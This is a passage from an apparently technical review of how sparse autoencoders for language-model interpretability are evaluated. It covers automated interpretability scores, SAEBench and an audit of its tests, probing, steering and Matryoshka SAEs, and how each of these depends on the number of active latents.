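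Suppose a latent fires on 40 percent of words that start with S and on nothing else, and that 8 percent of all words start with S. The describing model gets only words on which the latent fires, and writes "words that start with S". The second model gets that description, five words on which the latent fires and five random words on which it doesn't. It correctly predicts firing on the first five. Only about 5 percent of the words on which the latent is silent start with S, so it makes an average of 0.25 mistakes on the other five. The F1 score is 10/10.25, or 0.98, even though the latent doesn't fire on 60 percent of words that start with S.

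Such a test is less sensitive for rarer concepts. If a concept occurs in one word in 1,000, the words on which the latent is inactive contain very few examples of it, so the latent's score is almost perfect.

This could raise the automated scores of sparser SAEs even if their descriptions predict less accurately when the latents fire. A latent's average firing rate is L0 divided by the number of latents, so in a dictionary of 16,384 it is 1.2 percent at an L0 of 200 and 0.12 percent at an L0 of 20. Lowering L0 therefore makes latents fire less often on average, which makes their gaps harder to detect, and it also tends to create more gaps through absorption.

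Choosing all the test passages at random causes a different problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates then gets a perfect score, as does any other description that leads the judge to predict that the latent won't fire on those passages.

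Asking for the strength of each activation also has a weakness, because the usual scale runs from zero to the latent's highest activation and one extreme value can put most of the others in the same step. No version of the score can establish that a latent matches a feature of the network, since SAEs with random parts score nearly as well as trained ones.

### Telling similar texts and similar latents apart

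Anthropic's researchers designed two stricter tests after noticing that a latent which seems to represent flowers may fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another, so either the latent or its interpretation is imprecise. *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes one of them, a contrastive test. Claude receives a concept, such as "the color blue" or "survivorship bias", and writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves the concept. The test uses latents that fire on only one of the two sentences. Claude then sees the sentences along with other passages that activate such a latent, and has to say which sentence activated it.

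If both sentences mention flowers and the "flower" latent fires on only one, Claude can only guess. Such gaps therefore lower the score, which is an advantage over the usual method. But the test omits any latent that should have fired on one of the sentences and fired on neither, so a gap on the word "short" could still go unnoticed.

In the sort test, Claude sees the strongest examples for two latents and one more passage, and has to say which latent is more likely to fire on that passage. The researchers wanted to know, among other things, whether people could tell apart the closely related latents that often form clusters in SAEs. Pairs of these latents would make a good test of harmful splitting, because dozens of latents for the letter P are of little use to a reader who can't tell them apart. But the researchers compared SAE designs using randomly chosen pairs, and a latent for Arabic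 text is easy to tell from one for cake recipes, however finely the SAE has split either concept.

They chose which scores to trust by checking which ones improved as adding latents or training data lowered the SAE's loss. They already believed strongly, from earlier experiments, that a lower loss means better latents. Scores chosen this way can't provide fully independent evidence that lowering the loss makes latents easier to understand.

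On the chosen scores, the newer SAE designs did better than ordinary SAEs at the same reconstruction error. The differences among the newer designs were too small to interpret. Anthropic calls this work preliminary and notes that the tests measure only one notion of interpretability.

### Better encoders and more active latents

If having fewer active latents made each one clearer, methods with a lower L0 (the number of active latents) should get higher automated scores on the same model. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) compares three ways of encoding activations from GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 latents. The first is an ordinary SAE, and the second is an SAE whose encoder has an extra hidden layer. The third is sparse coding, which searches for each activation's code in many small steps instead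 of computing it at once.

| Encoder | L0 | Normalised squared error | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 35.7 | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
| SAE with an extra hidden layer | 31.1 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 18.6 | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

GPT-4o described 500 latents from each method, based on each latent's strongest activations and the words it promotes. A second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which new passages would activate the latent, and its predictions were scored by F1. Sparse coding used about half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE, but its latents were no easier to describe.

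This is a weak test of sparse coding, because O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it for an experiment of this size. None of its weights were exactly zero, so the L0 of 18.6 counts only weights above 0.00001. The best encoder was slightly sparser than the ordinary SAE, so the result doesn't support denser codes. But a difference of fewer than five active latents is unlikely to explain the jump from about 0.6 to 0.83. A more capable encoder may be better at detecting when each latent should fire, although O'Neill and colleagues say the reason still needs investigation.

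Combining SAEs into an ensemble increases the number of active latents rather than reducing it. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight SAEs in two ways. Naive bagging averages the reconstructions of SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Boosting trains each SAE to reconstruct what the previous ones left over, then adds up the results. Either way, the combined code includes every latent that fires in any of the eight SAEs, so its L0 is much higher than that of a single SAE. Gadgil, Lin and Lee also trained one wide SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble.

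| | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE | 0.690 | 0.840 | 0.803 |
| Naive bagging | 0.738 | 0.857 | 0.799 |
| Boosting | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.814 |
| Wide SAE | 0.714 | 0.852 | 0.805 |

The table gives average automated scores. The only large gain was for boosting on GELU-1L, a small one-layer language model, but the single SAEs for that model varied widely from run to run. Elsewhere the scores differed by less than 0.02. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's total L0 is not a reliable guide to how interpretable its latents are.

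For naive bagging, this result was almost guaranteed. The judge scores one latent at a time, without information about how many others are active. Each SAE in the ensemble is as sparse as the single SAE and trained in the same way, so its latents should score about the same. The wide SAE is better evidence, because Gadgil and colleagues trained it to have about the same L0 as the boosted ensemble, and it still scored no worse than the single SAE. But it also had eight times as many latents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of L0.

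### One active unit per image

One result seems to favour extreme sparsity. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for interpretable directions in a network that classifies small photographs. One of their methods was k-means, which sorts activations into clusters and represents each activation by the centre of its cluster. Every image belongs to exactly one cluster, so k-means amounts to a dictionary with an L0 of 1.

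They scored each direction by how similar its five most strongly activating images look to an image model. The k-means directions averaged −0.0159 and the best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188, in arbitrary units where higher is better. They had validated the method by checking that the image model's judgments agreed fairly well with people's judgments of neurons in early layers of another network, but people did not rate the k-means directions.

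This score would also reward the faults that too much sparsity causes. A cluster of small red circles scores higher than a latent for "red" because its five images are nearly identical, while the latent's vary in shape and size. This is true even if the network represents colour, shape and size separately. Klindt and colleagues also found the five images by measuring how far every activation points along the cluster's direction, rather than by using the assignment of each image to one cluster. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether a code with one active unit makes a good explanation.

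### The latents that do most of the work

An average score counts all latents equally, but some contribute far more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang call a latent's share of the total weight in a code its dominance. In the code "country, strength 3; starts with C, strength 2", the dominance of "country" is 60 percent. For each of more than 600 SAEs, they averaged each latent's dominance over many inputs and compared the most dominant quarter of latents with the rest.

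To avoid the problems with rare latents, they gave the judge three passages, on which the latent fires weakly, moderately and strongly, and asked it to rank them by firing strength using only the latent's description. Random guessing gets the full order right one time in six. They checked the method on 80 artificial latents by writing a second description for each that swapped the strong cases with the moderate ones. The correct description scored higher for all 80 latents on the ranking test, for 67 on a test where the judge predicts strength on a fixed scale, and for at most 22 on tests that only check whether the latent fires.

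The judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1 percent for the rest. The gap depended on the SAE design. It was 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, but Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no such gap. Zhang and Wang suggest this might be because those SAEs had a high L0.

Sparser SAEs also tended to concentrate more of the weight in a few latents. For GPT-2 Small, this held in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary width. Zhang and Wang ask whether a stricter sparsity limit breaks an activation into finer parts, or mainly drops minor latents so that the dominant ones account for more of the activation.

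The dominant latents were also more redundant. If two latents count as a pair when their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, latents in the top quarter typically belonged to 1.64 times as many pairs as the average latent. In one such pair, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired together on only 7 of the 366 tokens where either fired. Yet when Zhang and Wang added either latent's direction to activations where neither was firing, both directions made the same word more likely and had very similar effects overall. A reader who looked only at the passages where these latents fired would give them different names and not realise that they do nearly the same thing.

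This is weak evidence against sparsity, because the average gap of 2.3 points is small and is between latents within the same SAE. It doesn't show that a sparser SAE has less interpretable latents overall. Dominant latents might also be hard to describe because the network itself carries signals that are hard to name, as the work on dense latents suggests.

Two checks make it less likely that this is the whole explanation. The gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire about equally often. Dominant latents were also less likely than others to fire within a single concept in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where the concepts were known and no language model was needed as judge. So a good average score can hide that the latents a reader will meet most often are somewhat less clear than the rest.

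### Comparing latents with human labels

Researchers can test whether a latent matches a concept that people have already labelled, rather than whether it has some description. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using photographs with human labels for attributes such as the pattern on a bird's belly.

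For each attribute, the method picks the latent whose firing best matches the labels, removes the images it accounts for, and looks for another latent that covers the rest. It stops when adding a latent no longer improves the group's F1 score. A group can therefore still match an attribute that is split across latents, for example when one fires on striped bellies in sparrows and another on striped bellies in hawks. The score also falls when an image has the attribute but none of the matched latents fires on it, a kind of miss that most automated scores don't count.

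A latent could match an attribute's labels only because the attribute usually occurs with something else, such as a particular background. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute. When a solid belly becomes striped, a latent matched to "striped belly" should switch on and one matched to "solid belly" should switch off. In their checks, the measures of these two changes were the only ones that reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

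The main finding was that wider dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. Moderate widths gave the best balance. Someone choosing by the sparsity–reconstruction curve would tend to pick a wider dictionary than the ones that did best on this test. Repeating the experiment with the width fixed and L0 varied would be useful, because a test that counts misses could show whether sparser latents are clearer.

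### Short and long explanations

Raters and automated judges score one latent at a time, but a person reading an explanation has to deal with the whole list of latents. Experiments with simpler models offer some evidence on whether a shorter list helps. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it combined them or only the result. The experiments had 3,800 participants in total.

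People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting what it would say, but they did not trust it more, as measured by how closely they followed its advice. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

How hard an explanation is to use depends on more than its number of items. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people work with sets of if-then rules of varying complexity. More complex rules mostly made people slower and had less effect on their accuracy. New intermediate concepts, which people had to learn before they could apply the rules, slowed them more than extra length did. So an SAE code with three latents such as "small red circle" may take more effort to understand than one with six familiar latents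 such as "red".

There seems to be a practical limit to how many concepts people can use in an explanation. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied explanations that list the concepts behind an image classifier's decision. It put the limit at 32 concepts, beyond which explanations became much less useful to people. Many published SAEs have more than 32 active latents on every token.

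But a short list doesn't require a low L0. A researcher can train an SAE with 200 active latents and show a reader only the 20 that matter most for the question, as circuit researchers already do. This keeps the explanation short without forcing the dictionary to absorb or merge features during training.

Selection also has a drawback, because what the reader doesn't see may matter. The descriptions that worked best in Oikarinen and colleagues' study were weighted lists of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which take longer to read than a single phrase but describe more of what a neuron does. When Marks and colleagues made a verb-agreement circuit small enough to label, it left out most of the behaviour.

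## Which tasks gain from fewer active units, and which lose?

Someone reading an explanation may want few latents, but people also use SAEs to detect concepts, edit facts, steer a model's output and look for things they hadn't thought of. The best L0 isn't the same for all of these uses.

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare SAEs across several such uses. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 1,000, all on the same text in the same order. Their main results are for the widest of these SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

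### What the tests measure

SAEBench has eight tests. Three are already familiar: loss recovered, absorption on the first-letter task, and the automated interpretability score. The other five test how well the latents can be used for specific tasks.

- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier detects a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single latent that best separates texts with and without it.
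- RAVEL is the editing test in which Paris moves to Japan but its language stays French. A learned mask decides which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris".
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has seen only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The test sets the latents most related to gender to zero and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart.
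- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and measures how much more this harms the classifier for dentists than the classifiers for other professions.
- Unlearning pushes latents related to biology to negative values whenever they fire. The model should then fail questions about dangerous biology but still answer questions about history or geography.

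Suppose a biased classifier has 60 percent accuracy on balanced data, which rises to 75 percent when the gender latents are removed, and a classifier that learned the professions directly reaches 90 percent. The score for spurious correlation removal is then (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other classifiers by 5 on average, the score for targeted probe perturbation is 0.20 − 0.05, or 0.15.

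### Scores at low and high L0

Karvonen and colleagues found no number of active units (L0) that was best on every measure. Raising L0 improved reconstruction, reduced absorption, and raised the scores for editing facts and for targeted probe perturbation. Those two scores were highest at an L0 above 400, which is at least twice what most researchers use. Lowering L0 often raised the automated interpretability score. Sparse probing and spurious correlation removal sometimes worked best at intermediate values. As a compromise, they suggest an L0 of 50 to 150.

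Unlearning with published SAEs for Gemma 2 worked best in earlier layers and hardly at all in the latest layer tested, whatever the SAE width.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a low L0 harms editing by forcing several concepts into each active latent (feature composition), so that changing one fact disturbs another. This is plausible, but the design of the editing test also favours a high L0. In the two tests that remove latents from a classifier, SAEBench typically adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that only the chosen latents change. The editing test leaves the error out, so the model runs on the bare reconstruction, which is worse at a low L0. The better editing scores at a high L0 may therefore partly reflect better reconstruction.

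The interpretability score may be biased towards a low L0 for a similar reason. The judge is given 14 passages, four on which the latent fires and ten chosen at random, and predicts which of them activate it. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents with an L0 of 20, an average latent fires once in about 26 random passages of 128 tokens, so it is silent on nearly all the random passages. At an L0 of 640, it fires more than once per passage. The judge must then predict weak and incidental firings as well as clear ones, which is harder even with an equally good description.

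The results also depend on the model. The tests that use labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because it represents concepts such as spelling and professions only weakly.

### Which tests hold up

A compromise between tests is useful only to the extent that the tests are reliable. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of the measures in SAEBench. Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores of other SAEs during training, and, where possible, compared scores with the known features of SynthSAEBench.

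Targeted probe perturbation did badly on all three checks. With 20 latents removed, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues mainly report, one SAE's scores averaged 0.045, with a standard deviation of 0.016. By Chanin's formula, two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.063, more than the average score itself, for a single run of each to be enough to distinguish them reliably. With 50 or more latents removed, scores fell as training continued, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. On the synthetic data, with 10 latents removed, the score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the latents' directions matched the features.

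Spurious correlation removal was less noisy but not much more trustworthy. With 10 latents removed, its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the direction match on the main synthetic data, but this ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the features occurred. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 removed, an SAE made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends using neither test.

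The most reliable measure was a larger version of sparse probing, which SAEBench added after publication. It uses 113 datasets instead of 5, following *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). With one latent per concept, a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs is enough to be meaningful, compared with 0.035 for the original version. Even this measure separated close variants of the same design poorly.

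Even reliable probing and interpretability scores are no evidence about whether a latent's direction is right, because they depend only on when the latent fires. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent added the wrong vector when it fired. The probing and interpretability scores stayed the same, but the editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

Sparse probing can also give good scores to latents that fire too often, because the classifier learns its own threshold and can exclude weak firings that a person reading a list of active latents would see. In Chanin's synthetic data, the direction match held steady or rose with L0, while firing accuracy declined steadily in most designs. Probing scores followed the direction match more closely than firing accuracy. At a high L0, a latent can therefore make a good probe even if it is a poor detector by itself. The first-letter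 latents had this problem at an L0 of 640, firing on many words with the wrong letter.

Chanin did not repeat the comparison across L0 on language models, so which of the trends survive is a matter of inference.

| Test | Effect of a higher L0 | How far to trust the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Better | Very far, since more latents nearly always help |
| Absorption | Less | Not part of the audit; other results agree for Gemma but are mixed for GPT-2 |
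| Editing facts | Better | Low noise, but no check against known features, and partly an effect of reconstruction |
| Sparse probing | Mixed in SAEBench, better with 113 datasets | Well supported for probing, less so for reading latents directly |
| Automated interpretability | Often worse | Low noise, but no check against known features, and the task itself gets harder |
| Spurious correlation removal | Best at moderate values | Little |
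| Targeted probe perturbation | Better | Little |

Only the automated interpretability score is still clearly better at a low L0. The suggested range of 50 to 150 may be a sensible default for readable latents and tolerable reconstruction, but the audit removes one of the two tests that seemed to peak at moderate values. For detection or editing, the remaining evidence supports a higher L0.

### Probing more than a hundred datasets

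Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve probing, a task that people already do by other means. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, or whether a sentence is grammatical.

For each dataset, they ran Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of every text through an SAE. They then trained a classifier on the k latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They measured the classifier by AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

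Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while width made little difference. This fits the earlier result on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, where probing peaked near an L0 of 200. Using more latents in the probe also helped. Most of the study's comparisons therefore used the highest available L0 at each of three widths, with 16 latents for a probe that is easy to read and 128 for performance.

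Even these SAEs did not beat ordinary methods. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the activation. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data, so that the test data could not influence the choice. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. With the probes added, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on the test data fell slightly.

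A large, balanced dataset leaves little room for improvement, so they also made the task harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half the labels. On average, an SAE gave no meaningful advantage in any of the three conditions, though it might be expected to help because a classifier that chooses among ready-made concepts has less to learn.

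SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. This SAE had an L0 of 114, within the range that SAEBench recommends. The latent was too narrow for the concept, as latents in a sparse code often are, but the experiment didn't vary L0, so it can't show whether sparsity was the cause.

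Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when they gave the baselines a comparable improvement by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Much of the apparent benefit came from using more tokens rather than from the SAE.

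In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported similarly negative results on detecting harmful intent, a task closer to safety work. Peng and colleagues recount that DeepMind's interpretability team then decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues offer a reason for the failures. A code computed from an activation can't contain more information than the activation, and an SAE always loses some. An ordinary probe can use all the information in the activation. A higher L0 discards less, which suggests why it helps. For someone who already knows what to detect and has labelled examples, the best choice on this evidence is usually no SAE, or a fairly dense one if an SAE is required.

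Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a small advantage over an ordinary probe. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against SAEs as probing tools than against the latents as descriptions of the model.

### Steering

To steer a model with a latent, researchers add the latent's decoder direction to the activation while the model writes:

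new activation = activation + α × m × decoder direction.

Here m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its highest observed weight, and α sets the strength of the intervention. A latent for cake, for example, should make the model mention cake when asked about its favourite food.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether interpretable latents are also the best ones to steer with. If so, researchers could choose an SAE by its interpretability score. The study used 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, across three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five SAE designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820.

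The automated score from SAEBench measured interpretability. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction, and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2. If any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, even when the output contains the concept.

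Wang and colleagues compared the two scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steers better. The correlation was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the two scores agreed on about 65 percent of pairs. Interpretability is therefore only modestly better than chance for choosing which of two SAEs to steer with.

Many latents hardly affect the output when amplified, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the effective ones. They amplified each latent and measured the change in

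−log(probability of the most likely next token).

If the top token's probability drops from 0.50 to 0.25, this quantity rises by 0.69. They ranked latents by the size of the change in either direction, tried several groups from the extremes, and kept the group that steered best for each SAE.

The average steering score more than doubled in all three models, from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen, and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B, although these scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The paper reports a 52.5 percent improvement over the best earlier selection method, but that figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. The new method's average scores are 13 to 41 percent higher than the earlier method's, depending on the model.

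After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.082, which is not significantly different from zero. The table shows the correlation at each level of L0.

| L0 | All latents | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Before selection, interpretability scores predicted steering scores best among the sparsest SAEs. The table doesn't show which L0 steers best, because a group of SAEs can have a high correlation between the two scores and all steer badly. Each row also contains only 15 SAEs, one for each combination of model and design, so differences between the three models could produce some of the correlation. Only the correlation of 0.54 is clearly distinguishable from zero.

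The interpretability score may also become less informative as L0 rises. At an L0 of 820 in a dictionary of 16,000, an average latent fires about six times in a random passage of 128 tokens. Passages in which such a latent never fires would then be uncommon, and a judge's success at predicting them would be weak evidence that the latent has a clear meaning.

Wang and colleagues' second comparison shows that an SAE's average interpretability is little help in choosing an SAE for steering if one is willing to search for latents that work. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is widest for the most effective latents, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. The interpretability score is still the average for the whole SAE, while the steering score now comes from a few selected latents. Those latents might be very interpretable even if the SAE's average is poor.

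Chanin and colleagues directly compared L0 values on a much narrower task, changing the first letter that the model named, and found that an L0 of about 75 to 150 worked best. SAEs in that range are denser than many published ones but sparser than those that did better at editing in SAEBench.

There may be no reason to use an SAE for ordinary steering. Peng and colleagues describe a large comparison by Wu and others in which asking the model to include a concept and fine-tuning it on examples both worked better than steering with a latent.

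### When nobody knows the concept in advance

In probing, steering and unlearning, researchers act on a concept they have already named. Peng and colleagues argue that this explains most of the negative results for SAEs, because there are many good ways to act on a known concept. SAEs have an advantage when the goal is to find out which concepts matter, such as which ones predict clicks on a headline or which ones a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Logistic regression can detect any concept for which it has labels, but it can't produce a list of candidate concepts.

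"Unknown" here means only that the researcher doesn't know how a concept relates to the outcome. They may understand surprise, for example, without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. The SAE supplies candidate concepts, such as protests, economic inequality or questions about how to do something, and the researcher uses the data to find which of them matter.

Kantamneni and colleagues' own case studies are mixed evidence for this. They found that a latent that fires on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, and was often right when it did. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On examples with wrong labels, this single latent did considerably better than either a probe with 128 latents or logistic regression. Another latent revealed that the AI texts in a dataset of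 human and AI writing ended in a full stop more often than the human texts, which was a clue to their source.

However, a later check of the baselines found that logistic regression could have led to both discoveries. Where it disagreed most strongly with the grammar labels, the labels were also mostly wrong, and on ordinary web text the classifier for AI writing responded most strongly to punctuation. An SAE still has two advantages, though they are smaller than the first discoveries suggested. It can separate several influences where a single classifier gives only their combined direction, and public websites already offer descriptions of many latents.

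A low L0 also seems easiest to defend when SAEs are used for discovery. Peng and colleagues' distinction concerns what SAEs are good for, not how sparse they should be, but it bears on sparsity because someone looking for an unknown concept has to read the output. Short lists and clear latents therefore matter more than they do in classification, and gaps matter less. Suppose 200 of 10,000 headlines are about protests, and a latent fires on 120 of them and on nothing else. Those 120 are enough to suggest that protest headlines attract clicks, and the researcher can then label all the headlines and test the idea properly. A monitor built on the same latent would miss the other 80 protest headlines.

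At low L0, latents on the first-letter task had this profile of high precision and low recall. But a low L0 can also mislead a search. If hedging mixes a correlated concept into the latent for protests, that concept may be what drives the clicks, and the latent's strongest activating examples may not reveal it, which is a good reason to treat an SAE's findings as hypotheses.

L0 sets how many latents fire on each token, which matters for explaining a particular output. But a search for concepts that predict clicks tests every latent in the dictionary, so the number of candidates depends on the dictionary's width. If none of 1,000 latents were related to clicks, about 50 would still pass a 5 percent significance test by chance, and a wider dictionary would produce more false leads at the same L0.

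## Do methods that relax the sparsity goal give better features?

Several newer SAEs are designed to avoid absorption, composition or hedging, even though this worsens their score on the sparsity–reconstruction curve. They provide a test of whether L0 at a given reconstruction quality is the right target. If it is, their features should also be worse. Other designs let L0 vary instead of fixing it in advance, or add a new term to the training loss.

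### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a dictionary that contains smaller dictionaries, like a set of Russian dolls. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 of these each form an inner dictionary. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, so the loss is

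Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the five sizes. BatchTopK still sets the average number of active latents.

The earlier example of absorption shows how this helps. "Sun" was the activation (1, 0) and "short" was (1, 1), where the first number is the strength of "starts with S". Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent, and the full dictionary also contains the child latent for "short". If the parent latent does not fire on "short", the inner reconstruction is (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it fires, the inner reconstruction is (1, 0), with an error of 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct "short" exactly either way. An ordinary SAE's error therefore does not increase when the parent latent fails to fire on "short", while a Matryoshka SAE's error increases by 1 each time the word occurs.

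Bussmann and colleagues saw this effect in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fired on both.

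### What they give up and what they gain

The table compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs slightly less accurately but has about a tenth as much absorption. At higher L0 values, the language model predicts text about equally well with either reconstruction, so the lost variance seems to have little effect on its predictions. Training with five nested dictionaries takes about 50 percent longer.

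Matryoshka latents also seem less like combinations of simpler features. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which approximate each decoder direction using a few shared parts. The meta-SAEs explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions of the team's largest BatchTopK SAE, but only 42 percent for a Matryoshka SAE of the same size.

Karvonen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Matryoshka paper, found the same pattern in SAEBench. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven designs on the sparsity–reconstruction curve, but at an L0 between 40 and 200 it was best on five of the eight tests. In a later audit, Chanin advises against using two of those five, which leaves absorption, editing facts and sparse probing. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than other designs. This may be because nesting mainly repairs damage that a low L0 causes.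 Absorption in TopK SAEs for the same layer had nearly vanished at an L0 of 160.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs grows with dictionary width. Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that absorption rose with width in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. This matters because users of an ordinary SAE have to choose between a wide dictionary that covers rare features and a narrow one that keeps general concepts intact.

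It is less certain that Matryoshka SAEs find better features in general. Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on models trained to play board games, where the state of the board supplies a list of features to look for. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on these models, and slightly worse when L0 was above 150. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first, while Korznikov and colleagues ranked it last. The first-place ranking mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees. The evidence for Matryoshka is strongest for absorption on the first-letter task, which has the general and specific concepts that the nested loss is designed for.

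### The cost of narrow inner dictionaries

Narrow dictionaries tend to mix correlated features, and the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow. *Feature Hedging* therefore argues that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging.

The "short" example shows this too. Suppose 20 percent of inputs contain only the parent feature and 5 percent contain both. A parent latent that reconstructs these inputs by itself has the lowest error when its direction includes about 0.24 times as much of "short" as of "starts with S". This mixture lowers the inner dictionary's average error from 0.050 to 0.038. The full dictionary has lower error with a clean parent latent, because the mixture adds error on words like "sun". If both errors count equally, the best mixture still contains about half as much of "short" as before.

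Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds it, so the two effects can cancel out. *Feature Hedging* uses this by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 for the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents.

For Gemma 2 2B, the paper used five nested dictionaries, each with 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of 0.32. Over ten training runs, these SAEs did better on sparse probing and split concepts less than either ordinary or standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption remained low. But a single set of weights can't cancel both problems for every feature, because the size of the mixture in the example above depends on how often "short" occurs, and this frequency differs for other child features.

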